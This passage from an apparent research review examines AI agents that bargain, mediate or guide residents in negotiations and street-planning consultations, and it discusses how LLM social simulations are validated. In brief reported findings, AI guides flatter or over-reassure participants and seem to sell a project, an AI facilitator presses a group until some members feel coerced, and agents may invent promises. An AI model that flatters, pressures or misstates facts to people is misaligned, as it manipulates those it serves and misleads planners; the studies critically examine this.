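To compare Agnes with her agent under pressure, researchers need experiments with human participants, who can refuse a deal, rewrite an offer or object to the way an agent talks. In some of these experiments, the AI speaks for a person by making offers in their place, as a stakeholder agent does. Most of the studies below test AI that speaks to people as an adviser, mediator or guide.

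### Letting an AI bargain in one's place

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 people recruited online hand a negotiation over to an AI. The participants formed 81 groups of three and played three games, swapping coloured chips. The researchers privately told each player what each colour was worth to that player, and paid a bonus for gains. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined it.

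Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, helped players in a different way in each game. As an *adviser*, it suggested a move that the player could change. As a *coach*, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a *delegate*, the only role in which it spoke for the player, it made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop the move. In every game, players could decline the help on any turn and bargain for themselves.

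| Help available | Change in group's gain | Proposals made with AI (%) | Players who would choose it again (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 43.4 | 15.2 |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 48.5 | 19.3 |

The gain is a share of the most that a group could have earned. Groups without AI averaged 53.7 per cent of that maximum, and access to a delegate raised the average to about 62 per cent. But more than twice as many players preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate, and 21 per cent wanted no AI.

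The evidence for the delegate's advantage is suggestive at best. If delegates had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, or about 10 per cent after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. In addition, the groups without AI came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play with or without help.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30 per cent of players changed a proposal after hearing from the coach. Once they had decided whether to accept somebody else's offer, they kept to their decision 96 per cent of the time.

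But editing can't explain most of the difference between the adviser and the delegate. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help created an average joint gain of 3.20, almost as much as the delegate's 3.29. The gap was larger for offers that players made without help, which averaged 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers improved everybody's bargaining, but they concede that better bargainers may have chosen to play unaided when the only help available was a delegate.

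When players rejected or weakened good advice, they may simply have made mistakes. The researchers had fixed the value of every chip, so a player who shrank a profitable trade usually gave up money. Players could not learn from the instructions that the AI was good at the game. They also had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and spent about ten of those waiting for the model to respond. Under these conditions, they could easily have rejected advice they would otherwise have wanted.

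The other explanation is that the score omits something people care about. In the earlier games without AI, players favoured cautious trades and equal swaps, such as one chip for one chip. Zhu and colleagues argue that such offers can build trust, which the sum of chip values does not measure. Players may also value control for its own sake. One player who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Outside a game, control also matters for practical reasons, because someone who lets an AI agree to a bad contract is still responsible for it.

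Error seems the more likely explanation for the chip trades themselves, because the players were strangers using pseudonyms and had little reason to build a relationship. The preference for the adviser is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because players expressed it after trying all three kinds of help. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing players how much each edit lowered their score and letting them undo it. Players who kept the edit would be accepting a lower score in return for something the score doesn't measure.

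In a dispute about a street, the case for letting people edit their agents' proposals is much stronger, because nobody can assign Agnes her values. Suppose her agent proposes package B (strip, ramps and benches), and she changes it to package C (strip, benches and lighting). Her edit lowers her score by 35 points under the agent's point values but raises it by 25 under her own. A researcher who scored the talks with the agent's values would conclude that Agnes had reduced the gain, when she had corrected the agent's mistake.

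Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent acts on its own unless its user overrules it within a set time. This would suit Agnes if she had time to read the agent's proposals, but delegating would save her little effort if she had to check every one.

The delegates did not appear to exploit the other players. In delegate games, people who made all their own proposals gained slightly more on average than people who delegated (0.218 versus 0.201). Again, the better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves. The game also hid the use of AI from the other players, who might have been more suspicious of an offer if they had known an AI wrote it.

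### AI mediators with human parties

A mediator talks with the parties but leaves the decision to them. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with untrained human ones in an invented dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer claims to have received the wrong jersey and wants a refund, while the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies.

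The human disputants were 164 US residents who role-played the seller. GPT-4o played every buyer, because Hale and Gratch wanted disputes heated enough to need a mediator and many human buyers don't show anger. The sellers were acting out a dispute over a jersey and had not lost any money themselves. The experiment still goes further than *SoCRATES*, which tests mediators only on simulated parties.

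The sellers did bring some values of their own. Each divided 100 points among the four issues and could earn up to three dollars extra by winning the ones that mattered most to them. When Hale and Gratch had them divide the points again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58 on average). An agent that kept strictly to a person's first answers might therefore no longer match that person's priorities by the end of one conversation.

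GPT-5 wrote the AI mediator's messages, and a smaller version of it decided when to intervene. The human mediators were 50 other online workers with nearly the same instructions. Unlike mediators in *SoCRATES*, both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points.

| Result | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal (%) | 47.3 | 58.0 | 54.2 |
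| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off (%) | 38 | 7 | – |

The clearest effect was on the sellers' negative emotion, which fell from an average of 0.24 just before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 just after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not fall significantly after a human mediator's message. Hale and Gratch also found no significant fall in disputes without a mediator at the points where the AI would have intervened.

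GPT-4.1, a language model, scored these emotions from the messages. Its anger scores agreed moderately with people's ratings (correlation 0.58), but its scores for sadness and fear hardly agreed with them (0.10 and 0.03). So the experiment is reasonable evidence that sellers wrote less angrily after hearing from the AI, but not much evidence about their sadness or fear. Calmer messages also did not clearly lead to more deals. The differences in the table's second row could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4o was also able to walk out, so some failures were not the human's decision.

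Hale and Gratch also tested whether the AI mediator helped the two sides find deals that were good for both. They measured the room for such deals, which they call integrative potential, by comparing the buyer's points on the four issues (b₁ to b₄) with the seller's (s₁ to s₄):

integrative potential = 1 − (b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + b₄s₄) / (√(b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + b₄²) × √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)).

The result is 0 if both sides divide their points the same way and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. When they care about different issues, each can give up something that matters little to it.

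The AI's advantage over human mediators in total points seemed to grow with integrative potential, the room for joint gains, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The pattern was significant for the seller's points but not for the buyer's. A dispute that ended without a deal counted as zero points for both sides, so the total reflects both how many deals the parties reached and how good those deals were. A typical dispute had little room for joint gains. A seller with average priorities would have an integrative potential of only 0.08, because both that seller and the buyer cared most about the refund.

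Judging by the mediators' messages, the AI may have helped by proposing specific terms. In one message, it proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. A human mediator told the parties that they would have to compromise, without suggesting how. Professional mediators might do much better than these novices. Hale and Gratch also cite an earlier study in which people mediated disputes between other people. The mediators whose behaviour most resembled an AI's suggestions achieved better outcomes, though they may have had easier disputes.

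A mediator that proposes packages can also push people towards one. In *AI-Supported Participatory Workshops* (Tomitsch, Fredericks and colleagues, 2025), nine professionals role-played members of a flooded community deciding whether to rebuild their suburb or move to higher ground. An AI voice called Sage summarised the discussion, answered questions and pressed them to decide. The participants believed that Sage worked by itself, but a hidden researcher was reading out answers from ChatGPT. The group reached a decision, but several participants later said they had felt coerced, which a count of agreements alone would have missed.

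The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, works more slowly. It drafts a group statement from people's written opinions and revises it after they criticize it. Zhu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can find an AI-written consensus clearer and less biased. They also cite a 2025 study by Kobiella and colleagues in which an AI moderator made a negotiation seem fairer and more efficient to its participants.

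Later research has questioned how well it serves people with unusual views. Jarrett and colleagues found that it tended to disregard these people's criticisms. Blair and Larson got better scores for the least satisfied participant, which raises the same doubt. But both findings rely on language models' judgements, so they don't show that the participants themselves felt ignored.

Another limit is that the Habermas Machine's participants discussed subjects on which most people already have opinions, such as immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage, whereas residents asked about a new pavement may first need to find out what the town is proposing (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Townhall*).

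### AI in public planning

Hausladen and colleagues tested AI guides for that earlier stage. They asked 200 people, most of them living in the United Kingdom, to imagine they were citizens of a fictional city voting on a street redesign. The plan, adapted from a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, would remove parking spaces and add bike lanes, trees and benches. About half of the participants read a web page with pictures, and the others watched a narrated 360-degree video. Everyone then chatted with two AI guides, which did not represent anyone. Flo answered factual questions, and Gustavo encouraged people to think about trade-offs and other people's perspectives.

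People who saw the video wrote more about the plan from memory (an average of 22 words, compared with 16) and recalled more of its figures correctly. They were also more likely to tell Gustavo who would benefit. One participant, for example, pictured strangers sharing fruit from the new trees. The recall test came before the chats, so the video caused the improvement in memory. Because everyone talked to both guides, the experiment can't show how the guides affected anyone's opinions or votes.

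Participants clearly gained a chance to ask about things the briefing had left out. Many wanted to know who would pay, and one asked whether taxes would rise. Others asked whether the new trees would take root, or who would clear up the leaves. The briefing, like the official documents, gave no costs or timetable, but the researchers had given the guides this information because people in pilot tests kept asking for it.

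Of the 200 participants, 53 per cent had high trust in the guides' information, and 74 per cent thought that other people should talk to the guides. Only eight complained, unprompted, that the guides agreed too readily, flattered them or over-reassured them, and most of these complaints were about Gustavo. Others may have noticed the flattery without mentioning it, or may have enjoyed it. Some participants also felt that the guides were selling the project.

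The vote was a poor test of how AI guides handle a value conflict, because at least 95 per cent of each group approved the redesign. Online comments on newspaper articles about the real project were almost entirely negative. People who comment on news stories are not typical of the public, but the participants were not typical either, since they lived in Britain and would never need to park in Lausanne. Four participants opposed the plan throughout their conversations, and Gustavo could not get them to consider another point of view. A real dispute would probably include more people like them.

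*CoDesignAI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) brings several residents into the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system with only simulated agents is of limited use for public participation, because residents can't contribute their own views as the design develops. Residents know things about their streets that planners overlook. A few representatives may give a distorted picture of a community, so Zhang and colleagues want to repeat the process with new groups of residents until much of the community has taken part.

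*CoDesignAI* simulates the experts but has real residents take part, because a town has too few planners and facilitators to attend every session. An AI facilitator summarises the discussion, and residents can add an AI planner or designer to answer questions. The system then edits a street photograph to show what the group has suggested. This division seems sensible because a real planner can check an AI planner's claim about the width of a pavement, but only residents can say whether they would rather have ramps or lighting.

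The facilitator waits until everyone has written something before it replies, so Agnes, who says little for the first hour of a meeting, would at least get a turn. But it also merges residents' suggestions into a shared list, so it can misrepresent them even though it has no stake of its own. Residents can edit the list before the system makes a picture.

*CoDesignAI* is a prototype, and Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tried it with a community. In their demonstration, one resident wants containers for rubbish and the other wants benches and planters, so a designer could satisfy both. The instructions for turning a discussion into a picture also tell the model to leave out costs, so a group could agree on a street that the town can't afford.

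*WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) describes a half-day workshop in Montreal in which 14 residents worked with designers and AI specialists. Working in five groups, they typed about 440 descriptions of public spaces into an image generator. Descriptions with too many features often produced cluttered pictures, so the groups had to negotiate over what to include. This limited their choices a little as a budget would, but it took no account of what each feature would cost to build.

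Participants found the workshop livelier than an ordinary consultation. But when one group asked for wheelchair-friendly benches, the generator added wheelchairs to the scene. It seldom adjusted the slope of a ramp or the space beside a bench, which determine whether someone in a wheelchair can use them. The residents spotted the problem immediately, but a scoring program that only checked whether a picture contained wheelchairs would not have detected it.

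In another project described in Mushkani's thesis on co-design, 30 community organisations helped to develop six criteria for public spaces over two years. The project collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used them to train an image generator. When residents compared the trained generator with the original, more than half of their judgements were neutral. They preferred the trained version in 70 per cent of the rest, which was only a third of all judgements. Stakeholder agents need this kind of check, in which local people judge how a system has interpreted local values, although this generator does not itself represent residents in a negotiation.

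### Whether people accept their agent

Researchers can learn whether Agnes endorses her agent only by asking her, or by giving her a real chance to refuse.

In none of the studies above did people judge an agent that had taken their place in a conflict over their own values. *Choose Your Agent* comes closest, because its delegates made real offers for people who could stop using them. About 35 per cent of the players never let the delegate make a proposal. But the researchers assigned the values of the chips being traded, so players could judge how well the delegate played, but not whether it accurately represented what they cared about. Hale and Gratch's sellers had their own priorities, but they bargained for themselves.

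Participants in the Habermas Machine respond to a text based on their own opinions. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as aiming for statements that participants with different views will endorse. But someone can accept a group's statement as a fair compromise without accepting that an AI should argue for her in the discussion. Even Jarrett and colleagues, whose agents stood in for individual participants, used another model to judge the result.

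Tomitsch and colleagues gave an AI agent, Sage, the role of a stakeholder in a workshop with 12 people. Sage played the river wetland and spoke for its species in the debate over whether to rebuild. The participants treated Sage much more like a member of the group than those in the earlier workshop had, and one wondered whether the wetland had a vote. The new role may not be the only reason, because Sage also had a warmer voice this time. The acceptance came from the other parties, though, and the wetland could not say whether Sage had represented it well. If the shopkeepers and the planner found Agnes's agent equally convincing, she might have more trouble correcting its mistakes.

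A study of endorsement would have to let Agnes read the transcript and reject the agent, the package or both. It would also need to test whether she would accept any polite agent that mentioned wheelchairs. Researchers could give her two unlabeled transcripts, one from her own agent and one from an agent built for another wheelchair user. If she accepted the other agent just as readily, her approval would be weak evidence that her own agent represented her in particular.

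## Arguments about representation and standards of validation

If Agnes read the two transcripts, picked out her own agent and approved of what it said, the town would have good evidence that the agent matches her. It would still have to decide what to use the agent for. The planner could use it to think up packages, cancel a public meeting on the grounds that the agent has already given her views, or count its vote as hers.

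Researchers disagree about these uses partly because "represent" has two meanings. A flood model represents a river if it predicts the river's behaviour well. A councillor represents her ward because its voters chose her and can remove her, even if she is bad at guessing what they think. Critics of simulation mostly argue about this second meaning, which concerns the authority to speak for people, while defenders mostly argue about prediction.

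### The case for simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers could eventually use language models' answers as if they came from human subjects. They identify five obstacles and consider all of them tractable.

| Problem | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | In a game where players choose a number from 11 to 20, models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17 | Put a long interview with each person in the prompt |
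| Bias | A model might play most US pharmacists as men, although 60 per cent are women | Give richer personal detail instead of bare demographic labels |
| Sycophancy | GPT-4 made more trusting choices than people do, perhaps because developers train models to please | Ask the model to predict a person's answer as an expert would, instead of playing the person |
| Alienness | Personality traits correlate much more strongly in models' answers than in people's | Develop theories of how models produce their answers, and keep testing them |
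| Generalisation | A model may be accurate only in the situations that researchers have already studied | Test predictions on data that did not exist when developers trained the model |

Anthis and colleagues' description of the challenges as "tractable" is a forecast, and they admit that alienness and generalisation are more fundamental than the others. Pew's detailed digital twins still showed flattening in 2026. However, Anthis and colleagues point out that most studies have used only a few of the available methods, so the failure of a one-line role prompt is weak evidence of what is possible.

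Asking a model to predict Agnes's answers, as a remedy for sycophancy, suits surveys better than bargaining, because a stakeholder simulation needs an agent that speaks for her. A designer could ask the model to predict each of her replies during the talks, and this approach would be worth comparing with ordinary role-play.

Their best evidence comes from a study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. On a measure adjusted for measurement error, GPT-4 scored 91 per cent, compared with 84 for lay forecasters. But the researchers didn't report how well it did on the results that people found hard to predict. Those results matter because a planner can already guess that wheelchair users dislike steps, but needs help with what she would get wrong, such as Agnes's preference for lighting over ramps.

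Simulation also has practical attractions. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals, from research papers to commercial products, for replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen cited speed, eight cited cost, eight cited a more diverse set of participants, and six cited protecting people from harm. One proposal put the cost at about a thirtieth of what online workers charge.

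Simulation's speed helps a town looking for options, because the town can run the same talks 500 times overnight and read every package they produce. Simulation also protects people from harm. Nobody should send real residents into a burning stadium to test an exit, or expose them to an hour of abuse so that a mediator can practise. Agnew and colleagues, who oppose substituting models for people, concede that the technical faults of today's models do not refute this argument about harm.

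Diversity is the weakest of the four attractions, because models tend to be least accurate about the groups that researchers find hardest to recruit. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a large set of repeated experiments in which models reproduced 77 per cent of main effects, but only 42 per cent in studies of sensitive subjects such as race or gender.

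### Assisting consultation or replacing it

Planning researchers usually say that their agents assist consultation rather than replace it. Zhou and colleagues describe their simulated Beijing residents this way, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues more generally that models can complement human participants but not replace them.

This is a claim about how people will use the software, so nothing in the software can make it true. Suppose the planner simulates the street dispute, sees that every agent accepts package B (strip, ramps and benches), and cancels two of her three workshops because money is short. The residents now have one workshop to speak at instead of three, even though she never decided to replace them.

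A town that promises not to replace residents with a simulator could make the promise checkable by announcing, before it runs any agents, which meetings it will hold and what residents will still be able to change. Anyone could later count how many residents took part and check whether they changed the package. If fewer residents take part whenever the town buys a simulator, the simulator is replacing them.

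### Consent and the power to object

Agnew and colleagues separate two kinds of objection to replacing human participants with models. The practical objections are that models invent facts, rely on training data that go out of date, represent minority opinions poorly, and can't reproduce reaction times or facial expressions. Better models might fix all of these problems. The other objections would apply even to perfect models, because they concern what people do when they participate.

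Agnew and colleagues take their idea of participation from Sherry Arnstein, who argued in her 1969 writing on public planning that real participation gives power to people who lack it. A participant can withhold information, opt out, express discontent and resist. When a model replaces the participant, whoever runs the model holds these powers instead.

This loss changes how a negotiation works. The planner has a reason to offer Agnes something, because the town faces a delay, a bad headline and perhaps a lawsuit if she walks out. If her agent walks out, the planner can restart the run with a milder prompt. Even an agent with exactly her values and temper would have none of her leverage, because its refusal harms nobody.

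Anthis and colleagues reply to the critics that only rigorous testing can settle whether simulation works. They summarise Agnew and colleagues as objecting because of "problems such as diversity". But poor diversity is one of the practical faults, which Agnew and colleagues already expect better models to reduce. Testing accuracy can't resolve the objection about power. Anthis and colleagues recognise that whether researchers could build good simulations is a separate question from whether they should, and they mainly address the first.

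The objection is stronger in settings where the person an agent replaces would have had more power over the outcome. Someone who answers a national opinion poll has very little power over what happens next, so she loses little if an agent answers for her. A resident at a planning hearing loses more, because she may be able to delay a scheme or force a change.

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) show what the power to object contributes even to an ordinary interview. They asked 19 qualitative researchers to bring a transcript from a recent study and then interview a language model playing a similar participant. The researchers were at first surprised by how familiar the answers sounded, but after several more questions they began to notice differences.

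Unlike some human participants, the model rarely challenged what a question implied. A researcher who studied ride-sharing had assumed that the apps told drivers too little, but some real drivers told her they had all the information they needed about their work history. Another researcher said of human participants that "they're not supposed to be a yes man". A third, who studied transport for people with mobility difficulties, wrote a long description of the participant and found that the model mostly repeated it back.

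This is a serious problem for a simulated street dispute, because the town chooses the questions. If the town asks Agnes to divide 100 points among four improvements, she might say that none of them matters if the bus no longer stops there, but her agent will divide the points.

These interviews show what experienced interviewers notice, but not how often it happens. The researchers knew they were talking to a model, they used simple role prompts on 2024 technology, and some feared that such tools would devalue their profession. The models could also disagree when told to, but an objection that a designer requested is weak evidence that a real participant would object, let alone to the same thing.

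### People who are absent anyway

Defenders of simulation reply, with good reason, that ordinary consultation leaves most people out. Agnes won't attend a town meeting held upstairs on a Tuesday evening. Surveys also miss people, and Anthis and colleagues list unrepresentative samples and non-response among the faults of human data. Without an agent, someone who was never going to attend would have no representation, whereas an agent might at least mention the dark street. The argument is stronger still for those who can't attend any meeting, such as future residents or the river wetland that Tomitsch and colleagues included in their workshop.

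However, an empty chair is easier to notice than a bad agent. A planner who sees that no wheelchair user came may go and find one. If an agent has already reported that wheelchair users support package B, she has no reason to look, and she won't discover that Agnes prefers package C (strip, benches and lighting). There may also be little text by or about people who miss meetings in the data used to train models, so agents may be least reliable for this group, which seems to need them most.

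Agnew and colleagues go further and argue that simulating marginalised communities to remedy their exclusion reinforces the low value that others place on their work and experience. This seems right if the town does nothing beyond the simulation, but too strong if the planner takes the agent's list of complaints to Agnes and asks her which are true.

A sensible rule would let agents for absent people add items to the agenda but give their agreement no weight. If an agent objects that the ramp is too steep, somebody can measure the ramp, so the objection is useful even if no wheelchair user has ever made it. If the agent agrees to the package, there is nothing to measure, and the town has learned only that a model produced a statement of agreement.

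### Values that form during the talks

The researchers whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed doubted the assumption, made so far in this argument, that Agnes has values for an agent to copy. They said that interviews create data, and one who worked on accessibility and privacy said that her participants came to recognise and express their access needs only gradually, as they talked.

Survey research partly supports this view. Hullman and colleagues cite studies suggesting that only a minority of people have coherent political opinions that they can express when asked, and that people often answer the same question differently on another day. The sellers' priorities also shifted during Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute, so an agent that keeps to Agnes's first division of points may represent priorities she no longer holds.

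One reply is that an agent could copy how Agnes's preferences change instead of a fixed set of points. If she would come to prefer package C in seven out of ten possible meetings and B in the other three, depending on who spoke and what they said, her agent should end up preferring C in about seven runs out of ten. Nobody can check this for Agnes alone, because she will attend only one meeting. But researchers could check it across many people, as meteorologists check whether it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance.

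Even a completely accurate simulation could lead a town to adopt a package that its residents would have supported after a conversation they never had. Suppose Agnes would come to support ramps after hearing a shopkeeper describe how his mother fell on the step. The simulation predicts this, so the town skips the meeting and builds the ramps. Agnes never heard the shopkeeper, so she still wants what she wanted before.

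This is also true to some extent of citizens' panels, whose members may reach conclusions that the wider public hasn't had time to consider. But the panel members have at least changed their own minds, and can explain why to their neighbours.

### What makes a model represent its target

Philosophers of science have long studied *surrogative reasoning*, in which a scientist learns about a target by examining a model of it, as an engineer learns about a bridge from a scale model. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) applies their accounts of how this works to language models.

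On the *naturalist* view, a model represents its target because the two share relevant properties, such as the proportions of the bridge. Agnes's agent would therefore represent her only if something in the language model corresponds to the way she weighs ramps against lighting. *Inferentialists* require only that scientists use the model to represent the target and can draw conclusions about the target from it. A simple table of Agnes's points would meet this standard, even though it does not resemble her mind.

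Language models make the naturalist standard very hard to meet because they are *epistemically opaque*, meaning that people don't know what steps a model takes to turn a prompt into an answer. *Reliabilists* respond that researchers may trust an opaque simulation if its record shows that it usually works. Critics reply that a flawed procedure can give right answers.

Suppose an agent correctly predicts nine of Agnes's ten past choices. The researchers then discover that it nearly always picks the last option in a list, and that the questionnaire happened to put her favourite last nine times. The agent predicted her choices without representing anything about her. A reliabilist can correctly answer that the researchers should have shuffled the options, but researchers have to think of each such test, and an opaque model gives them little help in guessing which one it will fail.

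Flórez Sánchez argues that rejecting every scientific use of language models until someone can explain how they work would be too rigid, since scientists don't fully understand the mind either. But he thinks a good record justifies trust only in the area where the model has performed well, and he calls it careless to extrapolate from one mental domain to others. Accurate predictions of people's opinions about streets therefore don't justify trust in the concessions an agent makes.

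An agent's explanations don't solve the problem of opacity. Hullman and colleagues cite experiments in which models' explanations left out parts of the prompt that had affected their answers. If an agent explains that it accepted package B because the electricity company will replace the street lamps, something else in the prompt may also have affected its decision. People give unreliable accounts of themselves too, but psychologists have had many years to learn how those accounts go wrong.

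Because agents write fluently, researchers are also tempted to explain their behaviour as they would explain a person's. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, give the example of a social media simulation whose researchers reported that posts from the other side "trigger or upset" the agents. The researchers had measured toxic wording and added the explanation that the agents were upset, which would be right only if people had written the text.

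### How researchers validate simulations

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) review 35 studies in which language-model agents interact as simulated people. They judge the studies by *operational validity*. A model has operational validity if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose in the situations it is meant for, even if the model is not realistic in every respect.

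Fourteen of the studies relied mainly on resemblance to familiar social patterns, 12 on the judgement of people or other language models, and 12 on comparisons with data from people. Some used more than one main method. Only one relied mainly on internal checks, such as changing the settings to see whether the result holds. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous studies did not adequately establish operational validity.

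Familiar patterns, such as the group polarisation in AgentMediation, are weak evidence because different mechanisms can produce them. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* therefore calls for evidence about the agents, the mechanisms by which they interact, and the overall outcome. For the street dispute, that means checking Agnes's points, how her agent responds to offers, and the final package.

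Larooij and Törnberg expected language models to make validation harder than it was for older agent-based models, whose rules anyone could read. A language model is opaque, and it can also give different answers to the same prompt, stereotype the group it plays, or invent a memory. For example, an agent could win a concession by citing a promise the planner never made. Their review covers studies up to March 2025, and the title of the 2026 journal version describes validation as the field's central challenge. Another 2026 paper is titled *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

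### Partial replication and statistical correction

Hullman and colleagues examine a common approach they call *validate-then-simulate*. Researchers show that a model reproduces some human results, then use it in related situations where they have no human results. For instance, if agents match residents' ratings of 20 streets, a planner might trust the agents' ratings of 200 streets that residents haven't rated.

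A model may match human results because it was trained on them. Rossi and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3 divided a budget between highway and car safety, and showed the same preference for the status quo as the people in a 1988 paper. Because that paper is well known, GPT-3 may have learned the finding from its training text. The match is therefore poor evidence that it can simulate how people would divide a new budget in a town that nobody has written about.

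Small errors may also mislead if they fall unevenly across groups. Suppose wheelchair users would rate a package 3.3 on average and seniors 3.8, while their agents give 3.8 and 3.3. If the groups are the same size, the overall average is correct. But the simulation misidentifies the worst-off group, so a town that followed the maximin rule would help the wrong people. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, but a standard analysis of its labels was off by about 30 per cent.

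The alternative is *statistical calibration*, in which researchers ask a sample of real people the same questions and use the differences to correct the model's answers. The following figures are invented. A city builds agents for 1,000 residents who use wheelchairs, and the agents rate a package 4.0 out of 5 on average. The city then chooses 50 of these residents at random and asks them to rate the package themselves. Their agents had given it an average of 4.1, but the residents give it 3.3. The agents in the sample were therefore 0.8 points too favourable, and the city subtracts this error from the average for all the agents:

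corrected estimate = 4.0 − (4.1 − 3.3) = 3.2.

The method doesn't require the agents to be accurate. If they were all twice as enthusiastic, the sample would show a larger error, and the city would subtract more.

The calculation also shows how little the agents contribute. The 50 residents alone would have given an estimate of 3.3. The agents lowered it by 0.1, because the agents of the sampled residents were slightly more favourable than the rest, which suggests that the sample was too. Researchers can choose how much weight, λ, to give this adjustment:

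corrected estimate = 3.3 − λ × (4.1 − 4.0).

Setting λ to 1 gives 3.2 again, and setting it to 0 means the city ignores the agents. Researchers choose the λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible, so λ will be close to zero if the agents' answers are only weakly related to the residents'.

In practice, the gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined estimate was as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. In a study of two social surveys, the gain was up to 14 per cent. At that rate, the city's 1,000 agents would improve precision about as much as adding seven residents.

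The sample also has to be random, or researchers must know how it differs from the group. If the 50 residents all come to meetings, the city will learn only how wrong the agents are about people like them. Each group needs its own sample, since measuring the agents' error on seniors doesn't show how wrong they are about wheelchair users. If a small town has only 30 wheelchair users, asking all of them would be simpler.

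The correction gives the city a better estimate of the average rating, but it doesn't fix the agents, which will be just as enthusiastic in the next round of talks.

### Why a negotiation is harder to correct

Ratings suit this method because each resident and her agent answer the same question about the same package, and one resident's answer needn't affect another's. In a negotiation, each question depends on earlier replies. If Agnes refuses the planner's second offer and her agent accepts it, their talks take different courses, and her reply to the third offer can't be used to check her agent's.

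Errors also build up. If an agent had a 95 per cent chance of making the same move as Agnes at each step, independently of the other steps, it would match her on all 12 steps only 54 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches wouldn't affect the settlement, but researchers can't tell which ones without knowing how the human talks would have continued. They also can't correct an outcome such as a walk-out by subtracting an average error of 0.8.

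Researchers could instead correct a summary of the negotiations, such as the share that end in agreement or the wheelchair users' average rating of the final package. They would need human negotiations to compare with the simulated ones. Because the moves within a negotiation depend on each other, each negotiation counts as one observation, so 20 observations of a six-party dispute would take 120 people. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to measure a model's bias would be just as happy using the human data alone, and a town that had 120 residents negotiate over its street probably would be.

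### The standard each use requires

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends that researchers state when their conclusions hold and how far they apply. For stakeholder simulations, those conditions depend mainly on how people will use the results. The table lists a proposed standard for each use.

| Use | What the simulation must get right | Evidence to require | What people must be able to do |
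|---|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Whether each option is feasible | Costs, maps and measurements | Judge the options later |
| Choosing which ideas to try first | Which idea people will probably like more | Earlier rankings of similar ideas, checked against people's choices | Take part in the trial |
| Rehearsing a negotiation | The range of behaviour a negotiator will meet, including refusals | Comparison with records of human talks | Say where the agents behave unrealistically |
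| Estimating a group's rating | The group's average | A random sample from that group, with statistical correction | Decline to answer |
| Training an AI mediator | How people respond to the mediator's moves | Trials with people, scored by a measure the developers did not train on | Refuse a deal |
| Advising a council | How each group would fare and what it would object to | All groups' own judgements of the final packages | See the simulation's results and dispute them |
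| Making a binding decision | Each person's own choice | Accuracy is not enough | Authorise the agent, overrule it and appeal |

When the aim is to find options, an unfaithful agent does no more harm than a colleague with odd ideas. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper with Broska, Hullman similarly suggests using models to challenge researchers' assumptions about a study instead of to predict its result. A planner could ask an agent for ten reasons why wheelchair users might reject package B, then check whether any of them is true.

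A simulation used to choose which ideas to try only needs to rank them with some accuracy. Hullman and colleagues cite four simulated experiments, including one on bargaining over a mug, in which a model predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. The two effects it got wrong were small. A town can therefore trust a large simulated difference between two packages more than a small one. It should still try a few ideas that the agents disliked, because otherwise it won't discover which ideas they undervalue.

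Advice to a council needs a stricter standard than the word "advice" suggests, because councillors with little time may simply adopt it. They should see the simulated result next to what residents said about the same packages, with the disagreements marked. If there was no time to ask a group, whoever writes the report should note this and leave that group's score blank.

No level of accuracy would justify letting agents make a binding decision alone. Even if a pollster could predict every vote in the town, the town would still hold the election, because voting also gives the winner authority and lets people change their minds on the day. Agnew and colleagues allow for substitutes that participants help to plan and continue to supervise. Agnes could authorise an agent on those terms, though only for her own vote. She could read its proposals and withdraw it if it gave away the smooth strip.
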